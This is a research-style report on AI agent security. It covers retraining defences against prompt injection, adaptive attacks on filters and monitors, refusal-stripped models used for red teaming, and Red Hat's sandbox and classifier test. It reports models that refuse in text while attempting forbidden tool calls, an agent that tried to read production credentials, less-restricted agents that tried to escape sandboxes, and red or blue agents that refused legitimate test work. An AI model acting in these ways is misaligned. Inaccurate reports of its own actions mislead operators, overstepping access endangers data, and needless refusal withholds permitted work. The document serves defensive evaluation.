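Training reduced the number of broken pairs for gpt-oss-20b from 37 to 4, a fall far too large to be chance, and barely affected the model's usefulness. OpenAI had already trained the model to refuse harmful requests and to give instructions in tool results less authority than those from the user. gpt-oss was also among the American models that rarely complied when CAISI tried public jailbreaks. Despite this earlier training, an attacker with 248 attempts still took over the agent in almost every case. A company that chose gpt-oss because it refuses harmful requests would therefore have known little about the risk from an invoice containing malicious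 instructions.

The Genetic search also succeeded less often against PIPETTE than against two earlier methods that retrain the model. One of these, SecOPD, trains the agent to act as it would if the injection were absent. On Qwen3.6 27B, the search succeeded on 30% of pairs against SecOPD and 5% against PIPETTE. On Llama, it succeeded on 12.5% against the other method, Meta-SecAlign, and 2.5% against PIPETTE. The Llama percentages represent only five pairs and one pair, respectively, so they don't establish a difference.

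An agent can resist an attack and still fail the user's task. Across five static attacks on gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE reduced the average attack success rate from 47.3% to 2.2%, but utility under attack stayed at about 24%, half the model's benign utility. An attacker could therefore steal little through this agent but could still disrupt much of its work. The higher utility in the table, 82.5%, was measured on pairs that He and colleagues chose partly because an agent had completed the user's task on them while under attack.

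### Filters, isolation and retraining compared

Many defences do not change the model's weights. He and colleagues tested seven of them on Qwen3 4B with the same five static attacks, using 420 task pairs per attack. Prompt Guard and PIGuard are filters.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
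| Spotlighting | Puts markers around tool results | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifies tool results and discards suspicious ones | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Does the same with a different classifier | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
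| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans the actions before reading any outside text | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Retrains the model | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The filters lower utility under attack because they discard the whole flagged document. With Prompt Guard, the agent completed the user's task in 25.5% of attacked cases, fewer than with no defence. In the invoice example, the filter would remove the amount due along with the hostile text. Filters can also be much less effective against some attacks than others, which an average doesn't show. Prompt Guard let through almost no ChatInject attacks, but attacks that used the real names of the agent's tools succeeded 31.2% of the time.

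CaMeL divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the outside documents but has no tools. An invoice can supply an amount or a date, but it can't add a step that sends the payroll file. This design is a drawback for legitimate tasks that depend on what a document contains, such as when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Even with CaMeL, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, possibly because a planned step can still take a false value, such as a bank account number, from a hostile document.

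Retraining had the best average on every measure. It also adds little delay, which matters to a company whose assistant runs on a single server. The only extra work at run time is the agent's own reasoning. On ordinary tasks, Qwen3 4B took between 0.5 seconds less and 0.6 seconds more than before training, while MELON took roughly two to three times as long as PIPETTE.

But these defences do much worse against attackers who adapt than against static attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences using search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human testers. Static attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Zhan, Fang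 and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

Wen and colleagues saw the same weakness in Prompt Guard 2, which flagged every example of one static attack but only 16% of those from RL-Hammer. Yin and colleagues tested PISmith against filters and several other defences, and found that it more easily broke the defences that left the model more useful.

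PIPETTE's lead over CaMeL has been shown only against static attacks. CaMeL wasn't among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and He and colleagues didn't run their adaptive searches against it. Its design gives some reason to expect that adaptive attacks would weaken it less. Rewording an injection helps to deceive a classifier or a trained model, but it doesn't add a step to a plan that CaMeL has already fixed. Limits on the server's network and accounts have the same advantage.

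### How strong the adaptive attacks were

The evidence for PIPETTE's robustness comes from TAP and Genetic. On Llama, none of the 40 TAP searches succeeded against the trained agent, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate still runs from zero to about 9%, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. On gpt-oss-20b, Genetic succeeded four times, and the interval runs from about 3% to 24%.

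He and colleagues chose pairs on which static attacks had already worked against the untrained Qwen3 4B, so the set is harder for that model than a random sample would be. They advise against reading the results as an estimate for all 420 pairs. The same pairs may not be unusually hard for the other models.

The attacker, a refusal-stripped Qwen3.5 4B, seems to have been weak. Against the untrained Llama, TAP succeeded on 7.5% of 40 pairs with up to 250 attempts each, while ChatInject succeeded on 30.5% of the 420 pairs with one prewritten attempt each. The pairs differ, but He and colleagues had picked the 40 for their vulnerability, so one would expect TAP to do better. Its zero success rate against the trained Llama is therefore weaker evidence of robustness, since it rarely succeeded against the untrained model either.

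Results for Meta-SecAlign 8B raise the same concern. The Genetic search broke it on 12.5% of pairs in this test. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark in which a single wrong action counts as a success, RL-Hammer succeeded against the same model 98% of the time and PISmith 99%. The benchmark explains part of the gap, because AgentDojo's attacks often require several correct steps, which small models fail to complete. Yin and colleagues left Meta-SecAlign 8B out of their AgentDojo tests for this reason. However, when Nasr and colleagues ran a search of the Genetic type on AgentDojo, it succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, though they may have tested a larger version. Both the model and the attacker may therefore contribute to the low rates in PIPETTE's test.

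PISmith's attacker also has only 4 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make an attacker weak. It learned from many attempts against its target, whereas PIPETTE's test used an untrained model with general instructions. In Yin and colleagues' comparison on Meta-SecAlign 8B, TAP averaged 11% and the trained attacker 87%.

*Heads of Security* (2026) tests a different defence in a more demanding way, by training a separate RL-Hammer attacker against each target, including gpt-oss-20b. Each attacker trains for 1,240 steps with 80 attempts per step, or about 99,000 attempts. A comparable test of PIPETTE would train an attacker against the finished agent.

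He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they gave TAP and Genetic no instructions about PIPETTE. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with that information. An attacker who knew about PIPETTE's second check could try to present the file transfer as a necessary step in the user's own task, a kind of pretext that Nasr and colleagues found works against Sandwiching.

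The absence of gradient attacks is a smaller weakness. These attacks use the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help most, but Nasr and colleagues consider them currently unreliable on language models and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. The absence of human attackers matters more. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in their competition collectively broke every scenario.

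### What more attempts would do

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100, and 92% after 248 (1 − 0.99²⁴⁸). A company that tried each attack once would report a 1% success rate, even though an attacker who kept trying could almost always break the agent.

The attack success rate of 92.5% after 248 attempts on the untrained gpt-oss-20b is consistent with a success chance of about 1% per attempt. By the same calculation, the trained version's 10% corresponds to about 0.04% per attempt, roughly 25 times lower. Even so, at that rate an attacker who made 2,000 attempts would succeed on about 57% of pairs.

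Real attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. An iterative-adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so its later attempts may be better. But an attacker may also fail on some tasks however often it tries. Against GPT-5 nano on AgentDojo, a single PISmith attempt succeeded 24% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten would succeed at least once on 94% of tasks, but the measured figure was 38%. More varied training raised that figure to 75%, so improving the attacker helped more than making extra attempts with the same one.

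Attack success rates are therefore hard to compare unless the tests allow the same number of attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, reports a success rate of 0% to 1% on a benchmark with 21 scenarios when only the attacker's first turn is counted. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows up to 10 rounds, and PIPETTE's tests allow about 250.

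A supplier can't send the company assistant 250 invoices without attracting attention. But if they practise on their own copy of the model, they can see everything the agent does, including whether it still finishes the user's task. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attacker that uses this information to favour injections that leave the user's task intact, and notes that an attacker could realistically have this information in an environment they control. He and colleagues mention this attack but didn't test PIPETTE against it.

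If the company retrains its model and keeps the new weights private, the supplier can practise only on the public version, which gives the company some protection. An RL-Hammer attacker trained only on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B succeeded against that model every time, but only 43% of the time against Meta-SecAlign 8B, the retrained version. Publishing the retrained weights would let the supplier practise on them too.

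PIPETTE also makes only one pass: the red agent attacks the original model and the defender trains on the results, but no red agent then trains against the improved defender, as one would in Self-RedTeam. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks tends to fail against new ones, and that the attacks have to keep changing during training. In effect, He and colleagues reply that a second round might not get started, because their trained agents resist so many attacks that a new red agent would have few successes to learn from. Wen and colleagues had too few successful attacks against Meta-SecAlign and solved this by adding an easier target, so a second round may be possible. A second round would also show whether the first had left weaknesses that a 4B attacker couldn't find.

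## Two experiments on whether refusal in text predicts what an agent does

The users in PIPETTE's tests were innocent, so the agent had no reason to refuse their requests. Refusal should be more useful when the user is the attacker. If a user asks for confidential records and the model replies that it can't help, an operator would naturally assume that it had not accessed them.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested that assumption by comparing what models wrote with the tool calls they made. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared ordinary models with copies altered to refuse less, to find out whether refusal hinders legitimate security work.

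### Words and tool calls in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models the role of an assistant in drug trials, finance, a school, human resources, a law firm or server management. Each setting had four or five mock tools that returned invented records. Three of the models have open weights, but all six ran on providers' servers, so none of the results come from a local deployment.

Each setting had seven harmful requests. Most used a jailbreak, such as an invented emergency or a false claim of authority, and one was a direct request for the restricted data. The system prompt had three versions. The neutral one told the model to use the available tools. The safety-reinforced one also told it to check whether each action was authorised and to explain any privacy problem instead of proceeding. The tool-encouraging one told it to call the relevant tools before responding and to use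 all of them.

The software around the tools was either turned off, set to log calls silently, or set to block forbidden calls and notify the model. With two wordings of each request and three repetitions, each model had up to 6 × 7 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 756 attacked runs per system prompt.

Fixed rules determined which tool calls were forbidden, and a pattern matcher looked for a refusal in the model's final message. The GAP measure counts a run if both of these are true:

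GAP = (final message refuses and contains no personal data) and (model attempted a forbidden tool call).

In one example, the model told the user it had to follow data protection protocols, but had also called the tools that query clinical data and export documents. If personal data had appeared in its message, the run would have counted as a leak instead.

The table gives the share of attacked runs under the neutral, safety-reinforced and tool-encouraging prompts, in that order.

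| Model | Weights | Forbidden call attempted | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 20% / 5% / 26% | 2% / 1% / 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 69% / 27% / 84% | 21% / 7% / 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 67% / 43% / 76% | 4% / 5% / 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 79% / 62% / 50% | 4% / 7% / 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 70% / 36% / 75% | 8% / 6% / 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 77% / 40% / 85% | 7% / 4% / 8% |

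The safety-reinforced prompt made every model attempt fewer forbidden calls, but 219 GAP cases remained, just under 5% of the roughly 4,500 attacked runs with that prompt across the six models. Nearly half of these cases came from the law firm, where talk of privilege and confidentiality often prompted a refusal in text.

### How 79.3% and 28% describe the same results

The experiment's best-known figure, 79.3%, is a share of only the runs in which GPT-5.2 refused in text without revealing personal data. There were 266 such runs with the tool-encouraging prompt, and the model had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. Those 211 runs are 28% of all GPT-5.2's attacked runs with that prompt.

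An invented count shows how far apart the two rates can be.

| Invented model | Attacked runs | Text refusals | Refusals with a forbidden call | Share of refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 8% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% |

Model A's refusals are much less reliable, but model B more often refuses in text and still makes a forbidden call. Neither rate includes forbidden calls made without a refusal. If model A also makes such calls in 70 of its other 90 runs, it attempts a forbidden action in 78% of runs, and an operator who looked only at its 8% GAP rate would badly underestimate the danger.

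An operator can judge how informative a refusal is by comparing runs with and without one. GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden calls in 84% of runs with the tool-encouraging prompt. Subtracting the 211 GAP cases gives a rate of about 87% for runs without a refusal, compared with 79% for runs that ended in one. Its refusals were therefore almost uninformative about whether it had tried to get the data. The published rates imply that Claude attempted forbidden calls in 7% of runs with a refusal and roughly half of the others, so its refusals were informative. The open-weight GLM-4.7 was in between, at 53% and about 90%.

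### What a GAP case can mean

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but they scored the message that followed all the tool calls. A model might therefore look up the records, recognise that they are confidential, and decline to pass them on. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira consider this hard to explain as exploration, but a model that looked before deciding would probably also make a single lookup and then refuse.

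The consequences depend on the tool. If the company assistant opens the payroll file and then refuses to show it to the employee, the data may have stayed inside the company, but a refusal after emailing the file to a stranger comes too late to prevent the leak.

The blocking software also makes the GAP measure less reliable. When it stops a forbidden call and informs the model, the model's final "I can't provide this" may only be reporting the block. Cartagena and Teixeira found 511 GAP cases in the two modes without blocking. The rates in the table imply about 1,000 cases across all three modes, so roughly half came from the mode with blocking, which made up a third of the runs. Some of the 219 cases, and some of GPT-5.2's 211, are therefore probably not signs of a mismatch between what a model says and what it does. The rates of forbidden calls aren't affected, because the rules scored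 each attempt before the software stopped it.

Models can also score well by avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of attacked runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models attempted something forbidden 76% to 89% of the time. DeepSeek's improvement with the tool-encouraging prompt also came mostly from making fewer calls.

Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, though the samples were too small to rule out a change of less than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, it reduced leaks by between 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM. In one run with blocking, Claude identified the jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether the user had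 permission. The blocking software stopped these attempts, which would otherwise have exposed the credentials.

### The same request with and without tools

Several later studies compared a model's chat reply with its behaviour in a separate run with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) sent 384 harmful requests to each of five open-weight models. They counted how often a model that had refused in chat made an unsafe tool call when given tools and a matching request.

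| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R did best mainly because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt reduced Gemma's failure rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

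The versions with tools also used different wording, so Gupta and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to the tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, changing one thing at a time. A system prompt that described the model as an agent had little consistent effect. Showing the model the relevant tools reduced refusals in all eight, even when it was told to answer in words, and telling it to act reduced them further. For Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was 94% in conversation, between 40% and 55% with tools visible, and 10% when told to act. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from almost 100% to 79%.

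Rodríguez and colleagues scored conversations with a classifier and actions by looking for particular tool calls, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the models' ranking by refusals in conversation corresponded only weakly to their ranking when told to act. A company choosing between these models by their chat refusals could easily pick one of the worse agents.

Other studies find smaller effects. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images and found that tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary-sounding but unethical workplace requests to 30 models, 21 of them open-weight. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it made a harmful call while also refusing or raising an ethical objection.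 This figure is uncertain because, in a small hand-labelled sample, only two-thirds of the cases the judge put in this category belonged there.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the model, the prompt and how researchers count. All of these tests also concern harmful requests from the user, not hostile documents.

### Security agents that refuse less

A security agent may legitimately have to explain how an attack works or show that a vulnerability is real, so David and Gervais studied whether a model trained to refuse such requests does the job worse. They compared four open-weight models with less-restricted copies made by other people. They call the developers' versions "aligned", meaning trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour.

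The agents worked on 30 local tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that normally had no network access. The tasks were of five kinds, with six of each: finding a vulnerability, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that someone could trigger it, verifying a repair, and writing a report. Each model ran every task five times. In the largest pair, the aligned model also ran the tasks with two extra prompts, which brought the total to 1,500 security runs. Fixed checks determined success, and an evidence score from 0 to 5 counted whether the agent read the right file and named the relevant file, function, problem and supporting detail.

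David and Gervais also gave every model 20 small coding tasks unrelated to security, five times each. The table combines the two sets of these tasks. Each cell gives the aligned model's result first and the less-restricted copy's second.

| Pair | Security successes | Ordinary coding successes | Evidence score on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1/150, 21/150 | 0/100, 39/100 | 3.27, 3.91 |
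| Gemma 4 26B | 0/150, 16/150 | 0/100, 41/100 | 1.64, 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8/150, 3/150 | 1/100, 1/100 | 3.17, 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5/150, 0/150 | 1/100, 0/100 | 2.80, 0.21 |

The aligned 31B Gemma model never refused in any of its security runs, although the Gemma results on security alone look like strong evidence that refusal training hinders defenders. In a typical failure, it read the right file and then named the wrong function. It named the expected function or variable in 41% of runs, compared with 81% for the less-restricted copy. Telling the aligned model that the work was local, defensive and authorised didn't help, and it succeeded in none of 150 runs with that prompt.

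The Llama copy failed differently. Tool use was the main failure in 124 of its 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the aligned version. Qwen's two versions read the expected file every time and differed little. No Gemma model, with or without altered refusals, completed any task that required proving a vulnerability or verifying a repair.

Some models that refused less also took unsafe actions, such as trying to leave the sandbox. David and Gervais recorded these in 5.3% of security runs by the less-restricted Gemma 26B and 3.3% of those by the less-restricted Llama. They recorded none for the less-restricted Gemma 31B and Qwen.

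### Why the coding controls matter

Suppose an aligned model succeeds on 45% of security tasks and its less-restricted copy on 60%. The difference is 15 percentage points, and it is tempting to blame all of it on safety training. But if the aligned model also trails by 10 points on ordinary coding, say 60% to 70%, most of the difference has nothing to do with security:

security-specific difference = 15 − 10 = 5 points.

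The subtraction is valid only if a general weakness lowers scores by the same number of points on both sets of tasks, which may not be true if one set is much harder.

For Gemma 31B, the aligned model trailed the other version by 13 points on security tasks and 39 on ordinary coding, so the results show no deficit specific to security. The security gap was smaller partly because 12 of the 30 security tasks were too hard for either version. On the remaining 18, the aligned model scored 1/90 and the other version 21/90, a gap of about 22 points, which is still smaller than the gap on coding.

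David and Gervais set four conditions for concluding that alignment specifically suppresses security work. The less-restricted copy had to outperform the aligned model. The aligned model had to show more refusals, suppressed actions or security-specific omissions. The losses had to occur in necessary security steps, not in general planning or tool use. Ordinary coding had to show no comparable gap. The Gemma pairs failed the last condition, and the less-restricted Qwen and Llama didn't outperform their aligned versions. David and Gervais add that the altered copies aren't clean comparisons, because the people who made them may have changed more than refusal behaviour.

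The test software may also explain some of the Gemma results. An early version accepted only exactly formatted tool calls, and tool errors caused the aligned 31B model to fail all 50 runs of a smaller test, while the less-restricted copy failed only one run for that reason. The main experiment used software that repaired common mistakes, but the aligned model still completed none of the 100 ordinary coding runs. Google describes the model as suited to coding and agent work, so this result is surprisingly poor, and the model may have been badly matched to the test. The experiment can't rule out that refusal training harms security agents, but it shows that success rates on security tasks alone would have led to the wrong explanation.

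### Measuring refusal separately for each role

In a purple teaming exercise, a refusal by the target may mean that it resisted an attack. If the red agent refuses, no attack takes place, as happened when Dreadnode's orchestrating model declined to compose a legitimate test. If the blue agent refuses, a real weakness may go unrepaired.

Refusal rates can differ considerably even between small open-weight models. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks 25% of the time when it played the attacker in Self-RedTeam, while the Qwen models didn't show this problem. On the blue side, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defended live systems. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. Across the three models tested, the refusal rate was 44%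 for requests to strengthen a system's defences and zero for requests to analyse logs.

The models refused 21.8% of requests from users who said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests from other users. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024 and each exchange was a single message, so an operator would have to measure the rate again for a current agent.

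Suppose the company plans 100 attacks on its assistant and the red agent refuses to write 25. The assistant refuses in text in 60 of the other 75 cases, but attempts a forbidden call in 12 of those 60 and in 10 of the remaining 15. The attack success rate is 15/75, or 20%, if the company counts replies without a refusal, and 22/75, or about 29%, if it counts attempted forbidden calls. If it also counted the 25 unwritten attacks as resisted, the second rate would fall to 22% even though the assistant had not improved. If the blue agent then declined to analyse six of the 22 successful attacks, the company would have findings for only 16.

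The company should therefore test the target with the tools and system prompt it will have when deployed, and log each attempted call, whether it went through, and the final text. It should also count the attacks the red agent declined to write and the cases the blue agent declined to analyse, and measure the blue agent's performance on ordinary tasks. A refusal-stripped model could reduce refusals in either role but might use tools poorly, since the altered Llama could hardly use its own. The company could also test the infrastructure separately by removing refusal from the experiment, as Red Hat's testers did.

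## Red Hat's test: which controls hold when the model refuses nothing

When a model refuses a harmful request, the test ends before it reaches the rest of the system, so it can't show whether the server's account limits and network rules work. In May 2026, the software company Red Hat published *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, an experiment that avoids this problem. Red Hat engineer Roy Belio attacked an agent whose model refused nothing and recorded which of the surrounding controls still prevented harm.

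The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a command line, files and messaging services. Belio ran it on OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running programs in separate compartments, called containers, across a group of machines, called a cluster. He served the model himself with vLLM on a single graphics card.

Belio wrote 15 attack probes for garak, NVIDIA's scanner. Each probe is a small set of prompts of one kind and a rule that decides whether they worked. The probes covered six categories: stealing credentials, taking control of the cluster, disguising instructions in an encoding, escaping from the sandbox, misusing tools, and planting content in the agent's memory. He ran all 91 prompts at each of three levels of protection.

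The defence was a set of fixed controls that Belio had chosen in advance. No blue agent analysed the attacks or changed anything between prompts. The exercise was still purple teaming in a limited sense, because he used the attacks to judge each control and repaired one control by hand.

### Why the model had to cooperate

An attack on an agent succeeds only if the model attempts it, the attempt would work on an unprotected system, and the controls fail to stop it. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

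attack success rate = *a* × *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the share of attacks the model attempts, *b* is the share of those attempts that would work without controls, and *c* is the share of those that get past the controls.

Suppose *b* is 60% and the model attempts only 5% of the attacks. The success rate is 0.05 × 0.60 × 1 = 3% with a control that stops nothing, and 1.5% with a control that stops half of the working attempts. A test of 100 attacks is too small to tell these two controls apart. If the model attempts every attack, the rates are 60% and 30%, and the difference is obvious. If it attempts none, the rate is zero whether or not the control works.

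Belio's first candidates were too well aligned for this purpose. The closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated with 25% to 33% of the prompts for misusing tools. The open-weight Qwen3 80B cooperated with 83% of the prompts in one probe, which Belio still considered too few. Each probe had about six prompts, so 83% probably means five out of six, and he may have rejected this model over a single refusal. In such a small test, though, each refusal leaves a noticeable part of a control untested.

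He chose a copy of Qwen3.5 35B with its refusals removed, and it cooperated with everything. The method is nicknamed "crash test dummy" because the model undergoes the attack so that testers can inspect the protection around it.

Removing refusals sets *a* to 100%, but it may also lower *b*. Belio writes that the procedure degrades a model's reasoning and makes it hallucinate more, but also cites a claim of "zero capability loss" for one version of it. If the altered model is less capable, fewer of its attacks will work, and the controls will look more effective than they are. The altered Llama in David and Gervais's experiment could hardly use its tools, so almost any server would have looked secure against it.

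Belio's results without added controls give some idea of *b*, because the model cooperated with every attack and few controls limited it. Success rates ranged from 17% to 67%, so at least a third of the prompts in every probe failed without any refusal or added control. The model may have made mistakes, the platform's default settings may have stopped some attempts, or the scoring rules may have missed successes. A more capable model might have done more damage at all three levels.

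### The results at three levels of protection

At the first level, the agent had full access to its tools and no added controls. At the second, Belio moved the tools into a separate container, the sandbox, and restricted its network connections. At the third, he added a classifier that screened prompts for injections. Ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result among the probes in that category.

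| Attack category | No added controls | Sandbox and network rules | Classifier as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Cluster escalation | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Sandbox escape | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Tool misuse | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Memory poisoning | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

Each probe has about six prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by roughly 17 percentage points. In the last two rows, memory poisoning and at least one kind of tool misuse succeeded more often after Belio added the classifier. A filter that can only block prompts has no obvious way to help an attack, so these increases are probably due to chance. The results might move by similar amounts if Belio repeated the test with nothing changed.

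Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The test was meant to check the advice in Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026), which proposes six layers of defence for agents and matches each to components of Red Hat's platform. In *Deploying agents with Red Hat AI*, Red Hat (2026) says it chose OpenClaw because the agent showcases that platform. Red Hat is also a founding member of the OpenClaw Foundation. Belio wrote the attacks, picked the controls and scored the results on his employer's product. He did publish several results unfavourable to the product, including two categories of attack that still worked at the highest level.

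### Keeping credentials away from the tools

An agent needs credentials, for example to call a model or read a mailbox. At the first level, OpenClaw ran its tools in the same container that held 22 sensitive settings, including an authentication token, API keys (passwords that programs use with each other) and credentials for the cluster. Any command the model issued could read them. If a command failed, the agent passed the error message back to the model, which tried something else, so one prompt could lead to several attempts. These were still static attacks, because nobody rewrote the prompt in response to a failure.

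Three probes tried to steal credentials and succeeded 50%, 67% and 67% of the time. Belio then moved the tools to a container with none of these settings. The agent kept its keys in the original container and sent only commands to the new one, and all three success rates fell to zero.

If each of these probes had six prompts, successes fell from 11 out of 18 to none out of 18. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 tests. The zero is less precise, since its 95% confidence interval reaches about 19%. The stronger evidence is that the keys were not in the container where the commands ran, so no wording of the prompt could make a command find them there. The 18 prompts don't rule out some other route back to the container that does hold the keys.

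Cluster escalation fell from 40% to 0% after a network rule blocked connections from the sandbox to the server that controls the cluster. Here too, the mechanism is stronger evidence than the numbers, because the original 40% may represent as few as two successes in five prompts, and two successes could easily disappear by chance. Belio found by hand that his first network rule still left a way for data to leave the sandbox, and he corrected it. An automated scan can miss an opening like this if none of its prompts try it.

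The results for sandbox escape are harder to interpret. With the sandbox in place, 38% of these prompts still counted as successes, but when Belio tried eight ways of gaining administrator rights inside the sandbox by hand, all eight failed. Some prompts may have worked by a route he didn't try. The scoring rule may also have counted something short of an escape, such as issuing the command.

Belio doesn't recommend copying his sandbox. The container had far more privileges than security guidance allows, because the remote-login program inside it needed them. The attacks failed because commands ran under an ordinary user account. He points out that nobody had designed this as a defence, and that past bugs in the Linux kernel have defeated similar arrangements. He recommends running each container in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The cloud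 service he used couldn't do this, so the experiment didn't test the isolation that Red Hat recommends.

For the company assistant, separating tools from credentials would stop a hostile invoice from exposing the server's passwords. It wouldn't protect every confidential document, because the tools have to open documents to summarise them. If the payroll folder is available in the sandbox, only the network rules prevent the file from leaving. Belio gives no results for ordinary tasks at any level, so it is unknown how much the controls reduce the assistant's usefulness. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an independent benchmark for OpenClaw that scores each of 42 tasks on whether an attack succeeded and whether the agent remained useful.

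A permission can also be too broad even when the network rule is right. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent for a gym that had permission to use the booking system but no restriction on whose bookings it could change. Similarly, a rule might let the company assistant contact the payroll service without limiting which employee's records it may request. A sandbox controls which services the agent can reach, so the company needs a separate check on what the agent does with each one.

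NVIDIA's red team gives similar advice with a different emphasis. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats limits on outbound connections as mandatory and keeping secrets from the agent as a further recommendation, whereas Belio considered separating tools from credentials the biggest single improvement in his experiment. The two controls are compatible, since the network limit protects any data the agent can read, and separation reduces how much it can read.

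### The injection classifier

The classifier that Belio added at the third level is a small open model from the company ProtectAI, similar to Meta's Prompt Guard.

Most of the fall in the success rate of encoded instructions came before Belio added the classifier, though he credits the classifier with stopping them. The rate fell from 56% to 11% when he added the sandbox and the network rules, then to 0% with the classifier. These percentages fit a set of nine prompts, of which five succeeded at first, one after the sandbox and none after the classifier. If so, the classifier made a difference to only one prompt. In the abstract of a later conference talk, *Red Teaming AI Agents on OpenShift*, Belio (2026) nevertheless attributes the whole fall from 56% to 0% to the classifier.

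The classifier may have done more against sandbox escape, where the rate fell from 38% to zero. If there were eight prompts, successes fell from three to none, which could still be chance. Belio could have tested the classifier more easily by running it on the 91 prompts without the agent and reporting how many it flagged, because a classifier of this kind normally gives the same result for the same text.

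The classifier let through some of the most dangerous prompts, including direct requests to give an outsider remote control and to send a system file to an outside server. It learned to recognise text that tries to override a model's instructions, which these requests don't do. They are harmful orders from someone the agent treats as its user. One of the classifier's maintainers confirmed that it detects only injections, not jailbreaks, and only in English. Red Hat's software can combine several kinds of detector, which might catch more, but Belio didn't test a combination.

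All the attacks in this test arrived as messages from the user, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would detect an injection inside a document such as the hostile invoice. The source of an attack makes little difference to the sandbox, which treats a command the same way whatever prompted it.

The abstract of another talk makes the overall result look better than it was. In it, Belio (2026) states that the sandbox and the classifier fully stopped three of four attack categories. His article lists six categories, and four reached zero, all except tool misuse and memory poisoning. Belio says the probes are open source, which should allow others to repeat the test with more prompts and a different model.

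### Hostile content in the agent's memory

OpenClaw remembers a user's preferences by storing notes and standing instructions in files and rereading them in later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save hostile content in these files. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an attack that survives in memory as a lasting compromise, rather than a nuisance that ends with the session.

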